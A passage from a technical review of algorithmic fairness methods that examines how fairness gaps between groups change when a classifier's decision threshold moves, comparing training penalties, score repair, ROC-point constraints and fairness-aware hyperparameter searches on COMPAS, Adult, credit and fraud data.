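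A model with a small range isn't necessarily fair, because a constant gap of 20 points gives a range of zero. The table does put limits on the worst gap, however. For the kernel SVM with the bell-curve penalty, the gap can't exceed 9.6 + 4.0 = 13.6 points at any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. For Zafar and colleagues' method, the gap must reach at least 15.4 points at some threshold, since the smallest gap can't be below zero. The upper limits for the other five models are between 18 and 25 points, so they don't show whether those models have smaller worst gaps than Zafar and colleagues' method.

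Part of the kernel SVM's advantage may also come from the type of model. Chen and Wu's threshold test did not include a kernel SVM without a penalty, so the penalty's effect is clearest in the logistic regressions, where it reduced the range from 12.3 points to 7.7 or 9.8.

The results for demographic parity were weaker. With no fairness term, the gap in selection rates was 22.5 points at a threshold of 0.5, with a range of 14.5. All seven fairness-trained models, including the one by Zafar and colleagues, had gaps of 3.5 to 7.5 points and ranges of 5.7 to 9.8. Chen and Wu describe their models as only slightly steadier, and their accuracy fell to around 57%. A little under half of these defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended, so predicting that nobody will reoffend is right more than half the time. A score barely more accurate than that contains little information that could differ between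 groups, which may be why all the methods gave similar results.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 2020 experiment used one data set with one random split. The tables also don't give selection rates, and a threshold of 0.3 may select very different shares of defendants under different models, especially if the penalty bunches the scores together.

### Moving finished scores toward a common distribution

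Chen and Wu mention a simpler alternative, which is to leave training alone and map one group's scores onto the other's afterwards. Geometric repair, the method that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested in 2022, moves both groups' scores toward a distribution between the two:

1. Score a sample of people and sort the scores within each group.
2. Find each person's percentile within their own group.
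3. Look up the score at that percentile in both groups and average the two, giving the larger group more weight. This is the fully repaired score.
4. Move the person's original score a fraction λ of the way to the fully repaired one.
5. Using people whose outcomes are known, choose the λ that gives the smallest mean gap over 100 random thresholds.

In the example where group A's scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and group B's from 0.25 to 0.75, suppose the groups are the same size. An applicant at the 90th percentile scores 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B, so full repair gives both applicants a score of 0.80. With λ = 0.5, their scores would be 0.85 and 0.75.

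Full repair gives both groups the same score distribution, and therefore demographic parity at every threshold. The mean gap in selection rates shrinks in proportion to λ, so moving scores halfway in the example cuts it from 12.5 points to 6.25. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that the mean gap in other rates is a convex function of λ. Any local minimum is therefore also the global minimum, so a simple search finds the best λ.

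Full repair usually changes the scores too much to achieve equal opportunity. If a smaller share of group B repays and the bank approves the same share of each group, it can approve a larger proportion of group B's repayers than of group A's. In the test on race described below, a λ of about 0.73 was best for equalizing true positive rates.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, using two versions of the Adult income data. They used logistic regression for the comparison by race and a kernel SVM for the comparison by sex, and averaged the results over ten trials.

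| Comparison and rate | Mean gap, before / after | Worst gap, before / after | AUC, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, true positive rate | 21.9 / 2.5 points | 43.0 / 6.8 points | 0.834 / 0.816 |
| Race, equalized odds | 14.2 / 2.1 | 29.9 / 5.5 | 0.834 / 0.816 |
| Sex, true positive rate | 6.5 / 1.4 | 11.4 / 4.2 | 0.884 / 0.882 |
| Sex, equalized odds | 3.5 / 3.2 | 7.7 / 7.9 | 0.884 / 0.882 |

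Partial repair reduced the worst gap in true positive rates by race from 43 points to about 7, with a modest drop in AUC. An earlier method by Jiang and colleagues, which resembles full repair because it aims for demographic parity at every threshold, left a worst gap of 12.9 points and had an AUC of 0.800, lower than that of partial repair.

The equalized odds results are harder to trust because Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues measure equalized odds by adding the false negative rate to the false positive rate. Two groups can have the same sum even when they differ on both rates. In the shifted-score example from Hardt and colleagues, group A has a false negative rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 50%, while group B has the reverse. Both sums are 52%, so the measure would show no gap despite a clear violation of equalized odds. The reported figures are consistent with some cancelling of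 this kind. Before repair, the mean gap by sex was 6.5 points for true positive rates alone but 3.5 points for the combined measure.

In the comparison by sex, repair did not reduce the worst gap, which went from 7.7 to 7.9 points, well within the variation between trials. A method that preprocesses the model's inputs reached a slightly lower mean gap, 2.6 points, but its AUC was only 0.769.

A more important limitation of geometric repair for a US bank is that the bank must know each applicant's group to calculate the score. The repair never changes the order of people within a group, so each group's ROC curve stays the same, and one threshold on the repaired scores is equivalent to a separate threshold for each group on the original scores. In the example, a repaired threshold of 0.80 approves people in group A who originally scored above 0.90 and people in group B who originally scored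 above 0.70. The legal objections to separate thresholds apply here too.

Separate thresholds also get closer to equal opportunity when they are recalculated for each new requirement, so the advantage of repair is convenience. A company that sells scores could repair them once and let each customer choose a threshold.

### Constraining chosen points of the ROC curve

Making two whole distributions match is stricter than necessary if the bank will only ever use high thresholds. Vogel and colleagues (2020) therefore constrain a few points in the region that matters. For example, if a quarter of group A's repayers and 31% of group B's score above the same threshold, the gap at 1/4 is 6 points. Defaulters have a corresponding gap, and if both gaps were zero at every point, equalized odds would hold at every threshold.

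The training objective is the overall AUC minus a weighted sum of the gaps at the chosen points. Neither part changes smoothly with the model, so Vogel and colleagues replace yes-or-no comparisons with smooth approximations. The algorithm also has to find the threshold that corresponds to each point, because the scores keep changing during training:

1. Give each constrained point a provisional threshold and a coefficient between −1 and 1, both starting at 0. The coefficient controls the direction and strength of the push on that gap.
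2. Draw 100 training cases and adjust the model to improve the smoothed objective.
3. After every 50 adjustments, measure both groups' rates at each provisional threshold on validation data.
4. If the two rates are further from the target, taken together, than they are from each other, shift the threshold by 0.001. Otherwise, change the coefficient by 0.01 to push the rates closer together.
5. Return to step 2 until training ends.

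Between the chosen points, the bank has to rely on Vogel and colleagues' theorem about grids of tested points, which gives only a weak guarantee when the constraints are at 1/8 and 1/4. If the densities lie between 0.5 and 2, the formula allows the gap to be 31 percentage points larger between the chosen points than at them, more than the width of the whole interval from 0 to 1/4.

A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. As the threshold falls, the share of each group above it never falls. Suppose the gaps at 1/8 and 1/4 are at most 2 points. At any threshold between them, group A's rate is between 12.5% and 25%, and group B's is between 10.5% and 27%. The gap is therefore at most 14.5 points, whatever the densities are. In general, the limit is the largest gap at the constrained points plus the distance between neighbouring points. This is never looser than the theorem's limit, because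 the theorem multiplies the same distance by at least 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points between 0 and 1/4, the bank would need nine constraints, no more than 3 points apart.

In practice, constraints at two points did better than guaranteed. Vogel and colleagues trained small neural networks with constraints at 1/8 and 1/4 for both positives and negatives, and compared them with networks trained under an AUC-based fairness condition. All figures below are from test data, with gaps in percentage points.

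| Data | Fairness constraint | AUC | Gap among negatives, at 1/8 and 1/4 | Gap among positives, at 1/8 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | None | 0.72 | 26, 32 | 29, 29 |
| COMPAS | AUC-based | 0.71 | 6, 3 | 2, 6 |
| COMPAS | ROC points | 0.70 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Adult | None | 0.91 | 31, 36 | 2, 6 |
| Adult | AUC-based | 0.89 | 9, 17 | 6, 14 |
| Adult | ROC points | 0.87 | 6, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Bank marketing | None | 0.94 | 9, 18 | 0, 4 |
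| Bank marketing | AUC-based | 0.93 | 3, 11 | 27, 37 |
| Bank marketing | ROC points | 0.91 | 3, 5 | 6, 21 |

In the COMPAS data, the scores predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Without a constraint, a threshold that wrongly flagged 25% of the non-Black defendants who did not reoffend would have wrongly flagged 57% of the Black defendants who did not. The ROC constraints reduced this 32-point gap to 2 points, while AUC fell by only 0.02. In the plotted curves, the two groups' distributions nearly coincide over the whole interval from 0 to 1/4, not only at the two constrained points.

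The choice of constraint mattered on Adult, where the groups are men and women. The AUC-based condition reduced the gaps among people earning less than $50,000 but raised the gap at 1/4 among people earning more, from 6 to 14 points. High-earning women now tended to score above high-earning men. The ROC constraints removed nearly all of both gaps in the interval but lowered AUC more than the AUC-based condition did.

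Vogel and colleagues showed the same thing in a simulation, training on 100 random samples. The most accurate score for the simulated data already satisfied an AUC-based fairness condition, so adding that condition to the training objective changed nothing. The groups' false positive rates still differed by 38 points at 3/4. A constraint at that point closed the gap but lowered AUC from 0.80 to 0.75.

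The method failed in one respect on the bank marketing data, where the model predicts which customers will open a term deposit and the groups are people aged 25 to 60 and everyone else. The gap among positives at 1/4 rose from 4 to 21 points, even though training penalized that gap. The penalty may have been too light, since its weight of 0.25 was the smallest value above zero that Vogel and colleagues tried. Penalizing a gap in training does not guarantee that it will be small on new data, so the developer still has to measure it there.

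Vogel and colleagues' COMPAS results support Chen and Wu's broader conclusion that training can narrow gaps over a range of thresholds, though the two experiments use different models and measures. Accuracy fell by 5 or 6 points in Chen and Wu's equalized odds test, while AUC fell by 0.02 in Vogel and colleagues' experiment. These figures aren't directly comparable, but one likely reason for the difference is that Vogel and colleagues constrained only part of the range.

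### Moving the threshold in 2026

The two threshold sweeps from 2026 use some of the same data sets, but neither includes the three earlier methods, so they neither confirm nor contradict the older numbers.

*CAFP* tests counterfactual averaging, which works on any trained model that takes a person's group as one of its inputs. The developer scores each application twice, once with each group entered, and averages the two scores. If a model gives an application 0.50 with "man" entered and 0.40 with "woman" entered, the application gets 0.45 whichever group the applicant belongs to.

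If all the other inputs had the same distribution in both groups, the averaged scores would too, and demographic parity would hold at every threshold. Real data rarely meet that condition. Averaging removes only the direct effect of the group entry, so a model can still treat men and women differently through other inputs related to sex. In the Adult data, these include education, capital gains and marital status.

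The paper also states a theorem that the remaining equalized odds gap is at most half the average change in score when the group entry changes. This can't be right in general, because a model that ignores the group entry has an average change of zero, yet its scores can still differ between groups through the other inputs.

In the main results, the size of the improvement depended on the model. On Adult, averaging reduced the gap in selection rates from 18.7 to 11.6 points for logistic regression, but only from 19.3 to 18.4 for a random forest. On COMPAS, it reduced the gap for logistic regression from 23.6 to 16.3 points. Accuracy changed by less than 1 point in every case.

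The sweep varied the threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 without changing the models, for three types of model on three data sets. On Adult, averaging lowered the gap in selection rates across the whole range, while balanced accuracy stayed close to the original model's. The gap also fell consistently on COMPAS. On the German credit data, where the original gaps were smaller, averaging made less difference. A rival method, calibrated equalized odds, produced smaller gaps at some thresholds but was less stable.

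The gaps stayed smaller than the original model's across thresholds, but they did not disappear. The paper plots the results as curves and doesn't report the worst gap for any model. It also measured only selection rates, so it doesn't show whether equal opportunity holds when the threshold changes. For a bank that has to use a purchased model with sex or age as an input, averaging takes little effort and probably helps, but the bank would still need to check fairness again before moving its threshold.

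*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* varied something different. Its training method, SAFER, is for data with many small subgroups, such as older foreign-born women, where an apparent gap may be only chance. It works as follows:

1. Fix a decision threshold *t*, and replace the yes-or-no decision with a steep curve that rises from 0 to 1 around *t*.
2. For each subgroup, use the smoothed decisions to calculate the gap in true positive rates between the subgroup and everyone else.
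3. Estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce, given the number of people in the subgroup.
4. Penalize the part of the gap above that level, and add a much smaller penalty that applies to every subgroup.
5. Add the total, multiplied by a weight, to the prediction loss.

The steep curve in step 1 makes training depend mainly on people who score close to *t*, because only their decisions are likely to change. This suits an organisation that knows its threshold, but it gives no reason to expect fairness at thresholds far from *t*.

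The paper retrained SAFER at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, with five runs at each, and measured every model at the threshold it was trained for. The fairness measure is the average gap in true positive rates across subgroups, counting only the part that sampling error can't explain. On Adult, SAFER's average was lower than an ordinary model's at all nine thresholds, by between 0.1 and 1.4 points. On German credit the differences were tiny, because there was almost no statistically clear unfairness to remove. On COMPAS they were much larger:

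| Threshold | Accuracy of SAFER | Change in the average gap, compared with an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.0% | 0.0 points |
| 0.2 | 50.0% | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | 50.0% | −8.9 |
| 0.4 | 53.5% | −13.1 |
| 0.5 | 63.1% | −8.4 |
| 0.6 | 53.1% | −6.9 |
| 0.7 | 51.0% | −7.8 |
| 0.8 | 50.5% | −5.1 |
| 0.9 | 50.2% | −1.1 |

The sweep shows that retraining for a new threshold can usually reduce the gap at that threshold too, but the sweep doesn't test moving the threshold after training.

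### Why extreme thresholds look fair

In this version of the COMPAS data, exactly half of the defendants reoffended, so a model that gives everyone the same decision is right 50% of the time. At thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, SAFER's accuracy was 50.0% in every run. The paper describes its models as nearly constant classifiers at extreme thresholds and says these thresholds are not useful operating points.

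SAFER didn't reduce the gap at 0.1 because everyone got the same decision, so there was no gap to reduce. At 0.3, it reduced the average gap by 8.9 points by labelling practically everyone a future reoffender. The ordinary model must still have been giving different people different decisions there, or there would have been no gap to remove. At 0.4, where the improvement was largest, accuracy was only 53.5%. The paper counts every threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 as an improvement on COMPAS, but the model was much more accurate than a coin toss only at 0.5.

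German credit shows the same pattern. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, accuracy was 70.0%, the same as approving everyone would give, since 70% of the people in the data are good payers. On Adult, the models remained more useful, but at a threshold of 0.9 their accuracy was 76.2%, only 1 point better than predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000.

A gap can also be small before the threshold is so extreme that everyone gets the same decision. In the evenly spread example, this happens at a threshold of 0.9, where the bank approves nobody in group B. A sweep as wide as the one in *CAFP* almost certainly includes thresholds like this.

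A developer who runs a sweep should therefore record the selection rate next to each gap and leave out thresholds the organisation would never use. Averaging the gap over all thresholds makes the problem worse, because thresholds at which nearly everyone gets the same decision pull the mean toward zero.

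## Experiments that put fairness into the hyperparameter search

The bank trained all forty of its models before comparing them. Many developers instead use a search algorithm that chooses which configurations to try next and which to abandon, based on the results so far. If the algorithm also rewards fairness, the threshold at which it measures fairness affects which models it trains fully, as well as which one it finally selects.

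Researchers have handled that threshold in different ways. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues searched for models that catch fraud at a required false positive rate (*Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, 2021). Perrone, Donini and colleagues looked for the best-performing model within a fairness limit (*Fair Bayesian Optimization*, 2020). Simões and Correia rewarded an average of three fairness measures (*Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, 2026). Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tuned models that score CVs, using the distance between men's and women's scores (*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, 2026).

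| Study | Where the search measures fairness | Is that the threshold of use? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz and colleagues | At each model's own threshold for a 5% false positive rate | Yes |
| Perrone and colleagues | On predicted labels, at whatever threshold produced them | Only if the organisation keeps that threshold |
| Simões and Correia | On predicted labels for two measures, and over the whole ROC curve for the third | The benchmark tasks have no set threshold |
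| Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys | Over the whole distribution of scores | No, the test afterwards uses a shortlist of 100 |

### Catching fraud with a capped false positive rate

The fraud study used more than 500,000 online bank account applications made over six months. About 1% were fraudulent, typically made by someone with a stolen or invented identity who planned to use up the account's credit line. A "positive" is a fraudulent application and a positive decision is a refusal, so a false positive is a genuine applicant whom the bank refuses. The aim was to catch as much fraud as possible while refusing at most 5% of genuine applicants.

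Cruz and colleagues measured fairness as the ratio of the lowest false positive rate of any age group to the highest. Suppose there are two age groups with equal numbers of genuine applicants, and the bank refuses 5% of them overall. With a ratio of 35%, it refuses 7.4% of one group and 2.6% of the other. At 74%, it refuses 5.75% and 4.25%.

The search covered five types of model and their settings. It also covered how many genuine applications to drop from the training data, so that fraud made up 5%, 10% or 20% of what remained. It maximized

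α × fraud recall + (1 − α) × fairness ratio.

With α at 0.5, a point of recall is worth a point on the fairness ratio. Training every configuration fully would be expensive, so the authors' algorithm, Fairband, eliminates weak ones early:

1. Draw 81 random configurations and train each on about 1.2% of the training data.
2. On validation data, calculate each model's recall and fairness ratio at a threshold that meets the 5% cap.
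3. Keep the third of the configurations with the highest weighted totals.
4. Train the survivors on three times as much data and return to step 2, until one remains that has used all the data.

Fairband adapts Hyperband, a standard method that runs the same elimination process but ranks configurations on performance alone. A ranking based on 1.2% of the data can be wrong, since that is at most about 6,000 applications and 60 frauds. Both methods therefore repeat the process with fewer configurations and more data for each, starting with 34 configurations, then 15, 8 and 5. The whole schedule tries 143 configurations, trains ten of them on all the data, and uses about as much computation as 24 full trainings.

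A variant called FB-auto also adjusts the weight before each elimination:

α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average recall) + 0.5.

If the current models average 30% on fairness and 50% on recall, α is 0.4, and fairness gets the larger weight. This stops the search from settling on models that are strong on one measure and weak on the other.

The study trained more than 10,000 models on the fraud data and averaged each method's results over 15 runs. It also covered three public data sets, Donors Choose, Adult and COMPAS, each with its own rule for setting the threshold. Donors Choose concerns school projects at risk of missing their funding target. On Adult, the task is to identify people earning less than $50,000, as if for an assistance programme. In the table of test results, performance means recall for fraud and precision for the other data sets. Fairness is a ratio of false positive rates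 for fraud and COMPAS, and of true positive rates for Donors Choose and Adult.

| Data | Rule that sets the threshold | Performance, Hyperband / FB-auto | Fairness, Hyperband / FB-auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 5% false positive rate | 68.4% / 64.0% | 35.2% / 74.2% |
| Donors Choose | 1,000 positive decisions | 53.6% / 50.7% | 35.0% / 86.5% |
| Adult | 50% true positive rate | 99.0% / 91.6% | 54.1% / 90.9% |
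| COMPAS | 10% false positive rate | 73.6% / 70.1% | 51.2% / 90.0% |

Compared with Hyperband, FB-auto more than doubled the fairness ratio on the fraud data but missed about 44 more of every 1,000 frauds. Its models would approve an estimated 411 more accounts a month for genuine older applicants. Fairband with α fixed at 0.5 reached a higher ratio, 81.3%, but its recall was only 52.6%. Adding the fairness term to a different search method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, gave a ratio of 80.0% and a recall of 59.2%.

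Such gains are possible because models that perform about equally well can differ greatly in fairness. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues trained thousands of models on the Adult data for an earlier paper on Fairband, *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020). One model was 44.8% fairer than the most accurate model and only 0.8% less accurate, but a search based only on accuracy would not favor it.

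The 2021 search also included exponentiated gradient, a training method designed for fairness, as a model type. FB-auto never chose it on the fraud data, selecting only ordinary gradient-boosted models.

This is the best match in the literature to what the bank needs. The search compares each model at the threshold it would use, the threshold is the same for everyone, and the decision doesn't require knowing an applicant's age. The measured fairness is still somewhat overstated on the public data sets, where the models FB-auto selected were fairer on validation data than on test data. On Donors Choose, the fairness ratio fell from 98% in validation to 87% in testing.

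### If the cap changes

The researchers set each threshold on validation data to meet the cap, then kept it for the test data, as a bank would in production. So the 74% result applies to a 5% cap. The paper mentions 3% as another cap a client might ask for, but doesn't report how fair the selected models would be at that cap.

We can infer little about the ratio at a 3% cap from the result at 5%. In the example with two equal groups, the false positive rates are 5.75% for older applicants and 4.25% for younger ones. To bring the overall rate down to 3%, the bank raises the threshold and approves some genuine applicants it used to refuse. If they are all younger, the rates become 5.75% and 0.25%, and the ratio falls to 4%. If they are all older, the rates become 1.75% and 4.25%, so the ratio is 41% and younger applicants now fare worse. A mixture of the two could make the rates equal. The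 same model could therefore have any ratio from 4% to 100% at the new cap, depending on which genuine applicants score between the two thresholds.

A bank that has kept its models' validation scores can recalculate the ratio at 3% without retraining. But Fairband has already discarded most configurations because they did badly at 5%, some after training on 1.2% of the data. The best configuration for a 3% cap may be among the discarded ones. Choosing again from the ten fully trained models takes little compute and may be good enough, though it isn't equivalent to a new search.

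If the bank expects the cap to move between 3% and 5%, it could replace the fairness ratio in the objective with the lowest ratio across that range. Fairband needs only a number between 0 and 1, so the rest of the algorithm would stay the same. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

### Searching within a fairness limit

Perrone and colleagues use a limit where Fairband uses a weight. Their method builds on Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and predicts how well an untried configuration will do, and how uncertain that prediction is. They add a second statistical model that predicts the fairness gap. The search then tries the configuration with the highest value of

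expected improvement in performance × probability that the gap is within the limit.

Suppose one configuration has an expected improvement of 2 points and a 30% chance of meeting the limit, while another has an expected improvement of 1 point and a 90% chance. The search multiplies the two numbers for each configuration, getting 0.6 and 0.9, and tries the second. Until it finds a model that meets the limit, it chooses configurations only by their probability of meeting it.

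Ordinary models varied widely here too. Perrone and colleagues found that, among random forests predicting reoffending, accepting 67% accuracy instead of 69% reduced the measure of unfairness from 0.13 to 0.04.

They also found that fairer models tended to have stronger regularization, meaning settings that keep a model simple. Simpler models may really treat groups more alike. But regularization can also push scores closer together, so that most people fall on the same side of a fixed threshold and the gap between groups shrinks. Comparing selection rates would help distinguish these explanations.

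A fairness limit suits an organisation that must meet a number set by law or contract, and Perrone and colleagues argue that searching with one finds a usable model faster than searching all possible trade-offs between fairness and performance. Cruz and colleagues object that such a search explores only one trade-off, which may be unattainable, and doesn't show the developer how performance would change with slightly more or less fairness.

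The method treats the fairness measure as a black box, so a developer whose threshold moves could define the measure as the gap at whichever threshold gives 75% precision. The method also accepts several limits at once, so the developer could set one at each of several thresholds. One version estimates the chance of meeting all the limits by multiplying the separate probabilities, as if they were independent. With an 80% chance at each of three thresholds, the estimate is 51%. Gaps at neighbouring thresholds usually rise and fall together, so the true chance may be closer to 80% and the estimate would be too low. The other version avoids this error by recording only whether each model met all the limits.

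### Averaging three measures

The April 2026 study used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to choose the training data, the input features and the model together. Its objective gave 80% of the weight to predictive performance and 20% to fairness. The fairness part was the average of the demographic parity gap, the equalized odds gap and ABROCA, the area between groups' ROC curves. Simões and Correia compared this search with one that optimized performance alone, using 150 solutions from each search on each data set. The table gives the percentage change in each measure when the search included fairness.

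| Data | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | ABROCA | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −4% | −1% | +8% | −5% |
| Credit card | −30% | −26% | −4% | −29% |
| Bank marketing | −29% | −13% | +5% | −19% |

The two threshold-dependent gaps fell on every data set, while ABROCA rose on two of the three. The paper explains this as a conflict between different kinds of fairness, but the last column suggests another possible reason. On the credit card data, the true positive rate fell from 37% to 26%, so the models selected by the fairness search probably flagged fewer people overall, which leaves less room for the groups' rates to differ. Raising the original model's threshold might have had much the same effect on the gaps, and it would have left ABROCA unchanged.

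Simões and Correia anticipated an extreme version of this and included the true positive rate in the performance score to stop the search from achieving "fairness" by labelling everyone negative. This prevents that outcome but doesn't keep the operating point fixed. To find out how much of the improvement came from better models, they would have to compare the two searches at equal selection rates.

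This study also compares very small groups, because it measures gaps between the best- and worst-treated combinations of age, race and sex. On Adult, the equalized odds gap was 0.99 without the fairness terms and 0.97 with them. A gap that large means one combination had a rate near zero and another a rate near 100%, which can easily happen when a combination contains only a handful of people. A search is unlikely to reduce such a gap at any threshold.

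### Tuning on score distributions, then drawing up a shortlist

The recruitment study used 24,000 synthetic CVs with deliberately gender-biased scores as training targets. Its search minimized

prediction error + α × distance between men's and women's score distributions,

with a separate search of 50 trials for each of several values of α between 0 and 5. From the models that no other model beat on both terms, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys dropped those with too large an error and chose the one with the smallest distance. They did this for nine text encoders, the components that turn a written biography into numbers.

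They then tested the models on 4,800 CVs by shortlisting the 100 highest scorers, as a recruiter might. The distance was a good rough guide to how balanced the shortlist was. Removing names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies reduced the distance from 0.16–0.27 to 0.01–0.03, and the less-represented sex went from 19–25 of the 100 places to 40–48.

Among the nine models trained on the cleaned biographies, the distance did not predict how balanced the shortlist would be. The model with the smallest distance, 0.012, produced a shortlist split 41 to 59. The most balanced shortlist, 48 to 52, came from a model with a distance of 0.025. The second most balanced, 46 to 54, came from the model with the largest distance, 0.031.

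Chance could account for some of this, since a difference of seven people in a shortlist of 100 isn't large. But another reason is that the distance depends on all the scores, while the shortlist takes only the top 2%. A search can reduce the distance by aligning the middle of the two distributions, where most people are, without changing who reaches the top. An employer that knows it will interview 100 people should include the balance of the top 100 in the search, or at least check it before choosing a model.

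### Unprocessing

The unprocessing experiment by Cruz and Hardt, described earlier, casts doubt on such searches. With invented numbers, its reasoning goes as follows:

1. Model A is an ordinary model with 80% accuracy and a 20-point gap. Model B, trained for fairness, has 77% accuracy and a 5-point gap.
2. Give B whichever group thresholds maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness. It now has 79% accuracy and an 18-point gap, so A is the more accurate of two unconstrained models.
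3. Set new group thresholds for A that allow a 5-point gap. If A still has 78% accuracy, it beats the original B.

Only the last step is in doubt, because a model that is more accurate without constraints might not remain so under them. In the experiments, the model that was most accurate without constraints matched or beat the others at every permitted gap, and direct comparisons between pairs of models gave the same ranking.

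Unprocessing hardly changes ordinary models because, if scores are calibrated within groups, the cost formula behind the default threshold of 0.5 provably gives every group the same threshold. Models trained for fairness changed much more. Once unprocessed, they had about the same accuracy and gaps between groups as ordinary models. This suggests that the two kinds of training produced similar scores and differed mainly in the operating point.

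Cruz and Hardt varied their algorithms' hyperparameters partly as an indirect test of the approach used by Perrone and colleagues and by Fairband. André Cruz is the first author of both the Fairband papers and the unprocessing paper. His later experiments with Hardt are the strongest evidence against an argument he and his colleagues repeated in 2021, that adjusting a finished model is "inherently sub-optimal", like knowingly training a biased model and then correcting it.

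If an organisation can lawfully set a threshold for each group, a search that rewards fairness is probably wasted effort. The organisation should search for the best predictions and adjust the thresholds afterwards. Finding the thresholds usually takes a few seconds, while exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as its base model.

An organisation that must use one threshold, for instance because the law forbids group thresholds, has few ways to change the gap other than its choice of configuration. It therefore makes sense for the search to include fairness. Fairband's improvement from 35% to 74% came at a single threshold, without using anyone's age in the decision.

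The unprocessing result may also not carry over to fraud, because Cruz and Hardt maximized accuracy, and a model that approves every application in the fraud data is 99% accurate. Their optimization allows different weights for false positives and false negatives, so someone could repeat the experiment on fraud data, but the published results don't include fraud.

### Later work on adjusting finished models

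Later work has tried to identify when an adjusted model can do worse than one trained for fairness. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) takes Cruz and Hardt's results as a sign that ordinary training gets close enough to the best possible scores in practice. It also cites a weaker condition, from Globus-Harris and colleagues, under which adjustment does as well as fair training. The condition is that the scores are multicalibrated, meaning calibrated in many overlapping subgroups as well as in each main group. A developer can partly check this by testing calibration in as many subgroups as the data allow.

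*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap between groups within a limit, and finds that this classifier shifts the threshold for each group. It then shows how to aim for the same classifier by resampling the training data, changing the costs of errors during training, or adjusting a finished model. In theory, all three methods lead to the same decisions, so the choice between them depends on which gets closest with limited data.

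According to *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), three earlier adjustment methods are guaranteed to meet their fairness limit only as the amount of data grows without bound, so they may exceed it when data are limited. The paper's own method leaves a margin for error by aiming for a slightly stricter limit than required. For example, a bank that has promised a gap of at most 5 points might aim for 4 on its validation data.

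The advice to improve the predictions first also has support for models that predict a quantity, such as income, rather than a yes-or-no outcome. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) studies such models when they must give every group the same distribution of predictions. It shows that adjusting the predictions of a good ordinary model achieves the best possible worst-case error in a range of settings, and concludes that practitioners can concentrate on ordinary regression.

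By contrast, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that methods that build fairness into training typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the model optimizes both at the same time. It recommends adjustment mainly for systems already in use. This argument is plausible and may hold where predictions are poor or a person's group is unknown at the time of the decision. But Cruz and Hardt's experiments are evidence against it for tabular data with known groups.

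A developer who rents a closed language model can't change its hyperparameters or training, and can only adjust its outputs. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) asked such models, including GPT-4o, for the probability of each combination of outcome and group, then trained a small classifier on the answers. This works even when the person's group is unknown at the time of the decision, because the classifier uses the model's guess. A lender that relied on a guess about an applicant's race would again face the legal problem of using a stand-in for race.

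### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Most methods have a setting that trades performance for fairness, such as α in Fairband. Trying many values gives a curve of possible results, but studies often pick one model from each curve and compare only those. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, showed how much this choice matters. They tested four methods for removing bias from text classifiers on the task of predicting a person's occupation, out of 28, from a biography. They then picked one model per method under each of seven rules and measured how far each model was from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness.

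Each of the four methods won under at least one rule for selecting a model, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing the rule. A method that repeatedly strips group information from the text representation won when the rule was to take the most accurate model. A second method won when the rule was to take the fairest model, and a third won when it was to take the model closest to perfect accuracy and fairness. The fourth won when the rule was to take the fairest model within 10 points of the original accuracy.

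Han and colleagues propose comparing methods by the area under each one's accuracy-fairness curve. The four methods scored 44.5, 44.0, 43.6 and 39.8. The last is clearly worse, but a half-point difference on one data set is a weak reason to prefer the first method to the second. The full area also includes results that nobody would accept, such as high fairness at very low accuracy, so they also propose a partial area that counts only the acceptable part.

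These curves vary the strength of the fairness setting but keep the same rule for turning scores into decisions, so they don't solve the threshold problem. In the occupation task, the model picks the most likely of the 28 occupations, so there is no threshold to move. For a bank, every threshold would have its own curve, and one method could do better than another at a 5% false positive rate but worse at 3%.

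The same caution applies to searches that return a set of models called the Pareto set, a popular alternative to weights and limits. A model belongs to this set if no other model is better on one goal without being worse on another. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) recommend such searches in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*. The organisation sees the available trade-offs before choosing, which is easier than fixing a weight in advance.

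But a Pareto set calculated at one threshold can leave out the model the bank will need at another. In the earlier two-model example, a Pareto search at 0.5 would have discarded Model 2, which was the better model at 75% precision. To keep such models, the search can treat the gaps at several plausible operating points as separate goals. This leaves more models in the set, which makes the final choice harder but gives the bank options if its requirement changes.

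### When capacity sets the threshold

Singh and colleagues optimized one shared threshold under a capacity limit. They set it on validation data and tested it on new data, so they measured fairness at the threshold used for decisions.

When the share of cases the organisation could act on rose from 10% to 40%, the average gap in true positive rates across all the models, data sets and weights tested fell from 14 to 11 percentage points, and recall rose from 26% to 68%. A hospital that opens more beds would therefore change the gap between its patient groups without changing the model or its fairness settings.

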